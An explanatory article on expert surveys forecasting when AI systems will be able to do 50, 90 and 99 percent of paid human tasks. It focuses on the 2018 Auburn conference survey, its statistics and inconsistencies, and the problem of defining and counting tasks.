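# Forecasting when AI systems will be able to do 50, 90 and 99 percent of human tasks

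## What a forecast of AI task completion says

A forecast of AI task completion estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do a stated share of the work that people do for pay. Such estimates usually come from surveys of AI researchers. In the summer of 2018, a team at Auburn University in the United States surveyed people attending three AI conferences. Their paper, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), reported a 50 percent chance that AI systems will be able to do 90 percent of human tasks within 25 years, or by about 2043. It defined a human task as any distinct task that people currently do for pay. A job consists of many such tasks, so an AI system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

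### The four parts of a forecast

The 2018 forecast has four parts. The task share is the percentage of human tasks that AI can complete, here 90 percent. The kind of system is all AI systems combined, so if one program reads X-rays and another translates contracts, both count. The alternative is a single system that can do the whole range of tasks. The probability level is how likely the respondent thinks it is that AI will reach the task share by the forecast date, here 50 percent. The date is 25 years after the survey.

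The table below starts from this forecast and then changes one part at a time. The last column gives the median (middle) answer from the 2018 respondents.

| Part changed | Task share | Kind of system | Probability level | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | All AI systems together | 50% | 25 years (2043) |
| Task share | 50% | All AI systems together | 50% | 10 years (2028) |
| Task share | 99% | All AI systems together | 50% | 50 years (2068) |
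| Kind of system | 90% | One broadly capable system | 50% | 32.5 years (about 2051) |
| Probability level | 90% | All AI systems together | 10% | 10 years (2028) |
| Probability level | 90% | All AI systems together | 90% | 50 years (2068) |

The same people answered the same questionnaire for all six rows, yet the dates range from 2028 to 2068. Those two years each appear twice, for different forecasts. For example, 2028 is the date for a 50 percent chance that AI can do half of human tasks, and also for a 10 percent chance that it can do 90 percent of them. A headline that "AI researchers point to 2028" could refer to either of these very different claims.

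In these rows the respondent supplies the date, but a survey can instead fix the date and have respondents supply another part of the forecast. Respondents to the 2018 questionnaire also estimated what share of human tasks AI could feasibly do at the time, in five years and in ten years. The median answers were 21.5, 40 and 60 percent. The answers were single best guesses with no probability attached, so they don't show how sure anyone was.

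Two further conditions stay the same throughout. The AI systems must perform at least as well as a typical human, and the forecast covers what is technically possible for AI, whether or not anyone has adopted it. The second condition matters when using the forecast to predict effects on jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed and when society feels the effects. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within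 two months of its launch), so the length of the delay for AI is uncertain.

### Medians, percentiles and cumulative curves

An invented survey with five respondents shows how a group's answers become a single figure such as "25 years". Each respondent estimates how many years it will take for the chance of AI systems doing 90 percent of human tasks to reach 10 percent, 50 percent and 90 percent.

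| Respondent | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Boris | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| Chen | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Dora | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Emil | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Median | 10 | 25 | 50 |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order of size. In the 50 percent column, it is 25 years. The mean, which is the sum divided by five, is 59 years, longer than four of the five answers, because Emil's answer of 200 years raises it. If Emil had answered 2,000 years, the mean would be 419 years and the median would still be 25. If Emil had answered "never", there would be no mean. Real answers are lopsided in the same way. On the question behind the 2043 forecast, the mean answer in 2018 was 65 years and the median was 25. This is why survey authors tend to put medians in their headlines.

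The median is the 50th percentile, and other percentiles mark other points in the ordered list. The 25th percentile is the answer about a quarter of the way up, and the 75th is the answer about three quarters of the way up. For the five respondents, these are 20 and 40 years. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles is a common measure of how much the middle half of a group disagrees.

The comparisons so far read down a column of the table, across different people. Each row shows one person's uncertainty. Chen sees a 10 percent chance that AI will reach the task share within 10 years, 50 percent within 25 and 90 percent within 50. Plotting these as three points, with years on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical, and drawing a smooth line through them gives a cumulative probability curve. The height of the curve at any year is the chance that AI has reached the task share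 by then. The curve never falls, because whatever has happened by year 10 has also happened by year 25. Subtracting the probability at the start of a period from the probability at its end gives the chance for that period. Chen therefore puts 40 percent on the years between 10 and 25, and leaves 10 percent for "later than 50 years, or never".

Ideally, each respondent would give the entire curve, as Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) point out in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Their survey of machine learning researchers had room to ask for only three points on it. The 2018 survey also asked for three.

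The 2043 forecast means that half of the respondents put their own 50 percent date at 25 years or sooner. They can still disagree widely about the probability by that date. In the invented survey, Ana gives a probability above 90 percent by year 25, while Emil gives one below 10 percent. The three medians in the bottom row also may not match any one person's answers. Here they match Chen's, but in a survey of 150 people the middle answer to each question may well come from a different person.

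### From "human-level AI" to shares of tasks

Pollsters asked researchers about the future of AI long before they asked about task shares. In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how many years it would take to arrive at a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie (1973) published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* and warned that such forecasting had as yet no objective basis. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the respondents as the audience of a lecture series, but Michie's article, which grew out of lectures, describes them as scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. The answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, according to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research project that collects AI forecasts. The median answer was 50 years, which meant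 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no other survey about human-level AI in the three decades that followed.

Between 2009 and 2017 such surveys became common. The first had 21 participants, all from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the breadth of human ability. Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012 and 2013, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, drew 170 responses from several groups of experts and gave a median of 2040 for a 50 percent chance. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues had 352 respondents and gave an estimate of 45 years. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh found medians of 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists.

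The surveys asked about different things, so their dates don't form a single series that shows expert opinion drifting later. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists the wording of each. The 2009 date refers to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to hold a conversation well enough to pass for a person. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical human. The 2016 survey required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Even people whose views had not changed would be expected to give a later date for that.

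Vague wording was one reason to look for a different question, and the lack of a metric was another. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020) notes that no metric exists for progress towards targets as broad as human-level machine intelligence, and suggests that this may be why earlier forecasts did so poorly. It contrasts these targets with chess, where players have numerical ratings. In 1995, the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake the best human player in 1997.

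A third reason to forecast how much AI can do, rather than how closely it resembles a human mind, is that the resemblance may not be what matters most for society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) argue in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that AI could have very large effects without ever reaching human-level ability. They point out that nuclear weapons have few uses but permanently changed warfare and relations between states.

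The 2018 survey applied that reasoning by asking only about percentages of human tasks. It was designed to study "transformative AI", defined as AI that transforms society by replacing humans in 50 percent or more of economically useful work, but the questionnaire left out that term, AGI and similar terms. The new question was also meant to be easier to answer. A researcher who builds specialised systems may be able to judge when such systems could do half of human tasks without having to imagine AI that improves itself, or a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

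Asking about a percentage of tasks still presupposes some way of counting tasks, and respondents may count differently. The percentage also doesn't measure how far AI has left to go. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system that beats humans in 80 percent of domains could be very close to general ability or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20 percent contains. The 2018 respondents seem to have held a similar view, since their median answers put 25 years between 90 and 99 percent of tasks, longer than between 50 and 90 percent. Still, someone who says "50 percent of tasks by 2028" commits to more than someone who says "human-level AI by 2050", because the first forecast describes an intermediate stage that others can at least try to check.

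### Who uses these forecasts

These forecasts are mostly for people who have to commit money or effort before the outcome is known. Sarma and colleagues name government officials who set national policy, investors, the heads of AI laboratories and research funders. The research agenda by Gruetzemacher and colleagues adds researchers in AI safety and AI governance, who need some view of timing to decide which problems to work on first. *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), the journal version of the 2018 survey, addresses scholars of the future of work and urges them to take scenarios of near-total automation more seriously.

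In the RAND analysis, a government benefits from staff who can evaluate AI systems whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or in 2050. Other decisions depend more on the date, since strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if transformative AI is near, and a wait-and-see policy on retraining workers makes sense mainly if it is far off. Better unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work, so a ministry that wants to be ready in time may find the 10 percent date more useful than the 50 percent date. Using the 2018 survey, it would plan for AI that can do 90 percent of human tasks by 2028 rather than 2043.

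It is unclear how reliable these dates are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". The choice of experts can also affect a forecast a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20 percent that AI progress would soon speed up enough to fit six years' worth into two, while skilled generalist forecasters gave 8 percent.

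Sarma and colleagues rate specific timeline predictions as a weak signal, and advise planners to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of optimising for a single year. The British government already does this. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from its science office, GO-Science, describes five possible futures that officials can use to test a policy. GO-Science built them by combining six uncertainties in different ways, and expects the real future to contain elements of each.

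Even a planning exercise needs assumptions about what will arrive and when. The RAND report describes war games held in 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

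## The 2018 survey that used the 50, 90 and 99 percent thresholds

The dates in the opening table, from 2028 to 2068, come from 164 people who completed an online questionnaire. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited them at three conferences in 2018. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) are large general meetings, and both were held in Stockholm between 10 and 19 July. The Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI) was in Prague from 21 to 25 August. It combined the annual AGI conference with a conference on AI designs inspired by biological minds and a workshop on joining neural networks to symbolic reasoning. HLAI attendees gave 27 percent of the completed responses, and for most of the questions they expected AI to reach the level described in about half the time that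 the other respondents expected.

### Who answered

The team says it approached attendees at random but does not describe how it selected them. Those who agreed to take part received a link by email and up to two reminders. Of the 406 people who gave an email address, 203 responded and 164 finished, a completion rate of 40.4 percent. This rate excludes everyone who declined at the conference, so it is not directly comparable with the 17 percent response rate that Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023) gives for the 2022 AI Impacts survey. The 17 percent is a share of everyone the AI Impacts team contacted.

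Gruetzemacher and colleagues also give a completion rate for each group in their 2019 preprint, but these rates don't match the counts in the same preprint.

| Conference | Addresses | Complete answers | Rate worked out from the counts | Rate in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML and IJCAI | 286 | 119 | 41.6% | 37.5% |
| HLAI | 120 | 45 | 37.5% | 50.6% |
| Total | 406 | 164 | 40.4% | 40.4% |

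The preprint's rates of 37.5 and 50.6 percent would be correct if 317 of the 406 addresses were from Stockholm and 89 from Prague, so the mistake may be in the address counts. The forecasts are unaffected because the number of complete answers is the same either way, but it is unclear whether HLAI attendees were about as willing as the others to finish the questionnaire or considerably more willing.

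Most respondents were graduate students, academics, researchers, engineers, executives or company founders. The team excluded seven respondents with other jobs, in fields such as human resources, sales and journalism, from its statistical analysis, leaving a sample of 157. Only seven women took part in the survey.

### What the questionnaire asked

The survey had 16 questions. Four asked for the respondent's first name, last name, employer and job title. Four "calibration" questions covered AI milestones that could plausibly occur within three years, so the team could judge how well people forecast. The other eight were about human tasks and computing power, and the team refined them in interviews with machine learning experts.

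Six of those eight concerned human tasks and were spread over four pages. On the first page, respondents estimated what percentage of human tasks AI could feasibly do in 2018, in five years and in ten years. The next three pages covered 50, 90 and 99 percent of tasks, in that order. On each, respondents estimated how many years it would take for there to be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that AI would reach that share.

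Our World in Data reproduces the text of the 99 percent question. It opens with the definition of human tasks and the example of the lawyer. Respondents then had to say in how many years they expected AI systems to "collectively" be able to do 99 percent of these tasks "at or above the level of a typical human". The question ends with the instruction "Think feasibility." The AI Impacts questionnaire has a longer instruction, "Think feasibility, not adoption", which makes a hurried reader less likely to forecast by mistake when employers will use the technology.

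The survey had five scenarios. In three, which the team labels "narrow", all AI systems together do 50, 90 or 99 percent of human tasks. In the other two, one broadly capable system does 90 or 99 percent. The team did not think such a system would be limited to half of human tasks, so it left out a 50 percent version.

The 2018 survey asked all respondents about 50 percent of human tasks first, then 90 and 99 percent on later pages. Anyone who wanted to be consistent would give a later date for 90 percent than for 50, and might choose it by adding some years to the earlier answer. A survey that varied the order could measure how much the order affects the answers.

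### How much AI could do in 2018, 2023 and 2028

The median answers to the first question were 21.5 percent of human tasks in 2018, 40 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2028, but individual answers covered the entire range of possibilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the figures have minimal value for quantitative forecasting. However, most answers for 2018 and 2023 cluster at the low end with a tail of high ones, while most answers for 2028 cluster at the high end with a tail of low ones. The researchers take this as a sign of some consensus that automation would advance a long way within the decade.

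These medians suggest an earlier date for half of human tasks than the direct question does. A straight line from 40 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2028 passes 50 percent after seven and a half years, around the start of 2026. On the next page of the questionnaire, the median date for a 50 percent chance of half of human tasks was ten years away, in 2028. The comparison is rough, since a best guess at a percentage isn't quite the same as a date with a probability attached. Even so, a difference of two and a half years between neighbouring pages gives an idea of how precisely to read the other dates.

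### The dates for the five scenarios

The next table lists the median answers in years from 2018. The last column shows the sum of 2018 and the 50 percent answer, rounded to a whole year.

| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Year of the 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, all AI systems together | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 2028 |
| 90% of tasks, all AI systems together | 10 | 25 | 50 | 2043 |
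| 90% of tasks, one broadly capable system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 2051 |
| 99% of tasks, all AI systems together | 25 | 50 | 99 | 2068 |
| 99% of tasks, one broadly capable system | 30 | 50 | 100 | 2068 |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also combined the answers in a second way. They fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, then took the median probability at each date to make one curve for the group. The table below gives the results of this aggregate forecast, rounded to one decimal place.

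| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Year of the 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, all AI systems together | 3.4 | 11.6 | 28.4 | 2030 |
| 90% of tasks, all AI systems together | 10.2 | 24.8 | 49.4 | 2043 |
| 90% of tasks, one broadly capable system | 16.1 | 33.2 | 59.5 | 2051 |
| 99% of tasks, all AI systems together | 22.1 | 50.4 | 96.6 | 2068 |
| 99% of tasks, one broadly capable system | 28.3 | 56.5 | 99.1 | 2074 |

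The two methods mostly agree to within two or three years. The largest difference is in the last row, where the median answer is 50 years and the aggregate forecast is 56.5. At the 50 percent level, the median is the same for many systems doing 99 percent of tasks as for one system doing so, but in the aggregate forecast the single system comes six years later. This is probably because respondents rounded their answers. Twelve of the 15 medians are multiples of five, and when many people answer "50 years" to both questions, both medians can be 50 even if some people expect the second event later.

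The means order the scenarios differently again. For 90 percent of tasks, the mean 50 percent answer is 65 years for all AI systems together and 61 for one broadly capable system, even though the single system is the harder achievement. The means are sensitive to a few very long answers, and they leave out people whose answers meant "never". More people answered "never" for the single system, so its mean excludes some of the most sceptical respondents.

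The team used bootstrapping to estimate how much the curves depend on who happened to answer. For each scenario, they drew 10,000 new samples at random from the existing answers, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the result each time. They then drew a band around each curve containing 95 percent of the results. The band reflects chance variation in who answered the survey, but it doesn't account for the possibility that AI researchers as a group are wrong in the same direction.

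The team points out that the lower levels of automation by many systems have the earliest dates and the least uncertainty. This is true if uncertainty is measured in years. The median dates for a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance are 23.5 years apart for half of human tasks, and 70 years apart for one system that can do 99 percent of them. But relative to how far off the events are, the uncertainty is greater for half of human tasks. The 90 percent date is 5.7 times as far away as the 10 percent date, compared with 3.3 times for the single system that can do 99 percent.

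The date readers associate with the survey depends on which scenario later writers choose to represent it. Our World in Data charts the 2018 answers beside two other surveys, using the scenario with 99 percent of tasks and all AI systems together because it judged that definition the most comparable with the others. The date for that scenario is 2068, whereas a summary that leads with 90 percent of tasks would give 2043.

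### Forecasts about computing power

For the last two questions, respondents saw a chart from the AI company OpenAI. According to the chart, the computing used to train landmark AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months over the previous six years. Respondents estimated the probability that this trend would continue for five years and for ten. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the aggregate estimate for ten years was above 75 percent.

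Ten years of doubling every 3.5 months means about 34 doublings, which would multiply the computing used for a landmark system roughly 20 billion times. Respondents may have meant only that computing would keep growing fast, without working out what the stated rate implied. If they did mean the stated rate, their confidence in it is a reason to be cautious about their answers on dates 50 years away.

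The other question asked how much faster AI research would advance if every researcher had unlimited computing. Just over half of respondents (51.2 percent) thought the pace would at least double. Many therefore saw computing power as a major limit on progress, and they also expected that limit to loosen quickly.

### Earlier dates from the HLAI conference

People at the three conferences differed in more than their choice of conference. They had different jobs and lived in different parts of the world, and either could affect their forecasts. To separate these influences, Gruetzemacher and colleagues used regression, which estimates how an answer changes with one characteristic while the others stay the same. Their model for the date has this form:

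log(years to a 50% chance) = baseline + role + region + conference + gender + error

A second equation has the same right-hand side, but its left-hand side is the logarithm of the gap in years between a person's 10 percent and 90 percent dates. The team uses this gap to measure uncertainty. The team estimated the two equations together because someone whose date is later than the model predicts may also give a wider range.

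With logarithms, each coefficient converts to a multiplier. For 90 percent of tasks and all AI systems together, the coefficient for attending HLAI is -0.676. Raising e (about 2.718) to that power gives 0.51, so HLAI attendees gave dates about half as far away as otherwise similar people at the other two conferences. This assumes natural logarithms, the default in R, the statistical software the team used. The 2020 journal article by Gruetzemacher and colleagues supports this assumption, since it gives a median of 15 years for HLAI attendees in this scenario, against 25 years for everyone.

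The table shows all ten HLAI coefficients as multipliers. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ.

| Scenario | Date, HLAI relative to others | p-value | 10%–90% gap, HLAI relative to others | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, all systems | 0.69 | 0.061 | 0.59 | 0.043 |
| 90% of tasks, all systems | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.43 | 0.001 |
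| 90% of tasks, one system | 0.50 | below 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.004 |
| 99% of tasks, all systems | 0.54 | 0.002 | 0.54 | 0.019 |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 0.46 | below 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.005 |

The evidence for earlier dates is strong at 90 and 99 percent of tasks and weaker at 50 percent. In the preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that the conference had a statistically significant effect on all forecasts, but this is true of the 50 percent date only with a lenient cut-off of 0.1. They were more careful in the abstract of the journal version, where they described the groups' forecasts for the current decade as similar and limited the difference to the more extreme scenarios.

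The team also concludes that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, but much of that finding follows from how it measured uncertainty. Suppose one person answers 10, 30 and 60 years and another answers 5, 15 and 30. The gap between the shortest and longest answers is 50 years for the first person and 25 for the second, though both ranges have the same proportions. In the last three rows of the table the two multipliers are almost equal, as one would expect if HLAI attendees shortened all three dates by about the same factor. The first two scenarios are the only ones where the gap is clearly narrower than the earlier dates would explain.

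No other characteristic had a comparable effect. Apart from the HLAI coefficients, the regressions contain 90 for role, region and gender. Four of these have p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would be expected to produce four or five. The four results include earlier dates for 99 percent of tasks from residents of Europe and North America, and wider ranges for 90 percent of tasks from residents of Asia. The sample had seven women, too few for a reliable estimate for gender.

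Even with the conference included, the model accounts for only about 6 to 16 percent of the variation in forecast dates, depending on the scenario. Most of the disagreement is among people with the same background at the same kind of conference.

It is unclear why HLAI attendees expected faster progress. They may know more about what general ability would require, or people who already expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to attend a conference about it. The AGI groups in Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll also gave the shortest timelines. Whatever the reason, the overall medians depend on the mix of conferences. Surveying only ICML and IJCAI would probably have produced later dates, and surveying only HLAI would have produced 2033 instead of 2043 for 90 percent of tasks.

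### The "naive calibration" check

The calibration questions were meant to show which respondents forecast well. Two were about whether level four self-driving cars, which need no human driver under certain conditions, would be available by the end of 2019, and whether level five cars, which need none anywhere, would be available by the end of 2021. A third was about the quality of milestones achieved by the AI laboratory DeepMind. The fourth depended on the location. In Stockholm it was whether OpenAI's system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, and in Prague it was whether anyone would use deepfakes to influence the coming American elections.

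When Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote the preprint, some of these deadlines had not yet passed, so they could not score all the answers. They used a simpler test, which they called naive calibration. They counted any forecast of 0 or 100 percent as a mistake, reasoning that nobody without inside information can be certain about the future. Of the 157 experts, 41 gave at least one such forecast. The team then repeated the regressions with an extra variable for whether an expert was among these 41.

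The HLAI result barely changed. For 90 percent of tasks and all AI systems together, the coefficient moved from -0.676 to -0.645, so the predicted dates were still about half as far away. The new variable had no significant effect on the dates in any scenario, but it did significantly affect the ranges for 99 percent of tasks, where one group's range was 1.7 to 1.8 times as wide as the other's. The preprint doesn't specify which group the variable marks, so the wider ranges could belong either to the people who claimed certainty or to everyone else.

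The team called the results inconclusive and recommended a more carefully designed experiment. The comparison has further problems. Adding the variable appears to make the model worse at explaining several of the forecasts, which cannot happen in an ordinary regression on the same data unless the measure penalizes extra variables. The original figures for the two 99 percent scenarios are also identical to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The test is also crude, since a respondent who typed 0 percent for level five cars by 2021 may only have been rounding down from 1 percent.

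### The preprint and the journal article

The journal article appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in December 2020, and its main results match the preprint's. Its abstract gives the same dates for a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 and 99 percent of tasks, and rounds the share of tasks that AI could do in 2018 from 21.5 to 22 percent.

In the preprint, the survey is about "transformative AI" and the respondents are "experts", while in the journal article it is about "extreme labor displacement" and they are "practitioners". Respondents forecast only what AI could feasibly do, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise the HLAI result in the article's highlights as a 15-year median for "90% labor displacement". They had written in the preprint that the study was designed not to lead to conclusions about economic impact. The highlights also describe AI systems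 that "outperform" humans at 90 percent of tasks, although the questionnaire required only the level of a typical human.

The journal abstract and the preprint differ on one number by more than rounding can explain. In the abstract, the median dates for a 10 percent chance are 10 years for 90 percent of tasks and 15 years for 99 percent. The preprint also has 10 years for 90 percent of tasks with all AI systems together, but for 99 percent it has 25 years, or 30 for a single system. A new analysis of the data could have produced the lower figure, but it would be odd for the 10 percent date to fall by ten years while the 50 percent date stayed at exactly 50 years. A mislabelled figure is perhaps more likely, because 15 years is the preprint's 10 percent date for one broadly capable system that can do 90 percent of tasks.

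The preprint's figure of 25 years is safer to use because it fits the aggregate forecast of 22 years for the same scenario. The choice matters most to planners who prepare for early arrival. The journal abstract implies a 10 percent chance that AI can do 99 percent of human tasks by 2033, while the preprint implies the same chance by 2043.

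## What counts as a human task, and as completing it

Checking whether AI can do 90 or 99 percent of human tasks requires a list of those tasks. In their survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined them as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do" but did not provide a list or a rule for calculating a percentage of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, notes in a review of methods for predicting automation that the survey did not define "automatable" or the percentages. Respondents had to decide for themselves what both meant.

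### Hard cases for the definition

The definition covers "unique" tasks, so each task counts once, however many people do it. Millions of people drive lorries for a living and perhaps ten repair a particular kind of antique clock, but a system that could do either task would raise the percentage by the same amount. If the full list had 10,000 tasks, a system that could do 99 percent of them would leave 100, and the number of people who do those 100 for a living might be a few hundred or a few hundred million.

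Rare tasks also make it harder to say what is feasible. No company has much reason to build a system for work that ten people do. If developers could build a clock-repair system with existing methods but nobody had done so, some respondents might count clock repair as feasible and others might not.

Jury service is doubtful for a different reason. Many courts pay jurors a small fee, but jurors serve because the law obliges them to, so it is debatable whether they are "paid to do" it. Even if it counts, an AI system might weigh evidence as well as a typical juror and still be unable to sit on a jury, because the law requires a person. Whether the task is feasible then depends on whether the task is weighing evidence or being a juror. The AI Impacts surveys have respondents ignore any part of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, and use jury membership as the example. The 2018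 definition has no such exclusion.

Care work raises the same problem on a larger scale. A machine might lift a patient out of bed or give reminders about medicine, but some patients also value the company of another person, which a machine can't supply. AI can do the lifting if it counts as a separate task, but not if lifting and company are a single task called "care". This matters most at the 99 percent threshold, which AI could never reach if more than 1 percent of tasks needed a human by their nature.

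The word "currently" limits the list to tasks from 2018. Checking computer code written by AI is now a common part of a programmer's job, but hardly anyone did it for pay in 2018, so on a literal reading it doesn't count. AI could therefore do 99 percent of the listed tasks while many people earned a living from newer ones. Epoch AI's review treats it as a basic feature of automation that people move to other tasks when machines take over some, and that those other tasks change too. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives an example from the organisation's own podcast. Staff prepare questions in advance, and if AI took that over, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

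If the list is instead updated as work changes, the percentage can fall even though AI stays the same. For example, if AI can do nine of ten tasks and people begin doing five new ones that it can't do, its share drops from 90 to 60 percent. A fixed list is easier to score, but it describes work less accurately each year. In 2068, the median date for 99 percent of tasks, it would be 50 years old.

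### Counting by tasks, hours or wages

People who agree on a list of tasks can still calculate the share AI can do in several ways. In the invented economy below, people work 1,000 hours a week on ten tasks, and AI can do all of them except caring for frail people.

| Task | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Total weekly wages | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 100 | $60 | $6,000 | Yes |
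| Bookkeeping | 80 | $35 | $2,800 | Yes |
| Answering customers | 100 | $20 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Translating documents | 40 | $35 | $1,400 | Yes |
| Drafting contracts | 40 | $80 | $3,200 | Yes |
| Reading X-rays | 20 | $120 | $2,400 | Yes |
| Designing advertisements | 40 | $50 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Scheduling deliveries | 50 | $30 | $1,500 | Yes |
| Checking insurance claims | 30 | $40 | $1,200 | Yes |
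| Caring for frail people | 500 | $15 | $7,500 | No |
| Total | 1,000 | | $30,000 | |

AI can do nine of the ten tasks, or 90 percent. Those nine take 500 of the 1,000 hours, or 50 percent, and account for $22,500 of the $30,000 in wages, or 75 percent. The share of tasks measures how broad AI's abilities are, the share of hours is closer to how much of people's working time AI could take over, and the share of wages is how much of the wage bill goes to work that AI could do. None of these is a forecast of what would happen to jobs.

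Two people in 2018 could have expected this economy in the same year and still answered differently, because one counted tasks and the other counted hours. The first would have given that year for 90 percent and the second for 50 percent, thresholds that are 15 years apart in the survey's median answers. Some of the disagreement among respondents may therefore come from how they counted, but the questionnaire had no question about this, so nobody can say how much.

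Read literally, "unique tasks" means that respondents should count tasks, not hours. But the lawyer example refers to half of the tasks a lawyer "typically performs", and a respondent who pictures a lawyer's typical week may well think in hours.

How tasks are weighted matters in real economies too. According to the Epoch AI article, the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of around $70,000. If writing software and writing prose each count as one task, they have equal weight. Weighted by number of jobs, software counts almost five times as much as prose. Weighted by jobs multiplied by median pay, it counts about nine times as much ($226 billion versus $25 billion). The article also predicts that AI companies will put more effort into lucrative work such as coding than into writing. If that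 is right, AI's share of work may grow faster when measured by wages than by number of tasks.

### O*NET and the fineness of the list

Researchers often take their list of tasks from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), the US database of occupations and the tasks and skills they involve. According to Epoch AI's review, O*NET describes work at several levels of detail. The most detailed level is the "task", which often belongs to a single occupation, while many occupations may share a broader "work activity".

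The number of things a system can do depends on whether we count tasks or broader activities. Suppose 200 occupations each involve writing some kind of report. Report writing could then appear 200 times in a list of tasks but once in a list of activities, so a system that learned to write reports would be credited with 200 tasks but only one activity.

In the ten-task economy, someone could divide care into ten tasks, such as washing, dressing and feeding. The list would then have 19 tasks, and AI could do nine of them, or 47 percent. Someone else could leave care whole and divide each of the other nine tasks into ten. AI could then do 90 of 91 tasks, or 99 percent. The way tasks are divided can therefore move the share from just under the lowest 2018 threshold to roughly the highest, with no change in the AI or the workers.

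The shares by hours and by wages stay at 50 and 75 percent in both cases, because dividing a task doesn't change how long it takes or what it pays. But dividing a task can change these shares if AI can do only part of it. Suppose AI could keep a care worker's records but do nothing else in the job. If the list had one entry for care, none of the job's hours or wages would count as work AI can do. The hours and wages for record-keeping would count if it had its own entry.

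Whole occupations are an even coarser unit. Epoch AI's review describes a 2013 study in which Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers which of 70 occupations could be fully automated, then extended the answers to other occupations. The study put about half of US employment at high risk of automation. In 2016, Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks within jobs and found 9 percent of jobs at high risk across the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The two studies also covered different countries and used different methods, so the unit of counting may explain only part of the gap.

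A rule for what counts as a single task, which the 2018 definition lacked, can help limit arbitrary divisions. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, uses such a rule to measure the length of tasks AI can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is therefore a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

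### What "can complete" requires

In the 2018 question, "typical human" could mean an ordinary member of the public or, for radiology, a typical radiologist. The first standard is very low, since most people can't read an X-ray, and the second is high. The second reading makes more sense for paid work. The definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is more specific and more demanding, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile.

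An employer may care less about percentiles than about whether the work is usable. The Epoch AI article applied that test to a piece for the organisation's newsletter, which counted as done only if it was good enough to use. Claude Opus 4.5 failed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six newer models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

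The newsletter test also allowed human help. The writer gave Claude two rounds of feedback, about 40 comments, and still found so many small errors that rewriting the article from scratch seemed easier. If the feedback had worked, it would be unclear whether AI had completed the task or had helped a person complete it. The 2018 question was about what AI systems could accomplish "collectively" and didn't mention people helping them, which suggests but doesn't strictly require that the systems work unaided.

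Studies of automation often don't clearly distinguish between automating a task fully and helping a worker do it. Epoch AI's review separates full automation of a task from partial automation, which makes a worker more productive, and from deskilling, which lowers the skill a worker needs. In one study it covers, Eloundou and colleagues (2023) rated tasks by whether systems like ChatGPT could make them more than twice as fast, which can be true of a task that still needs a person every time.

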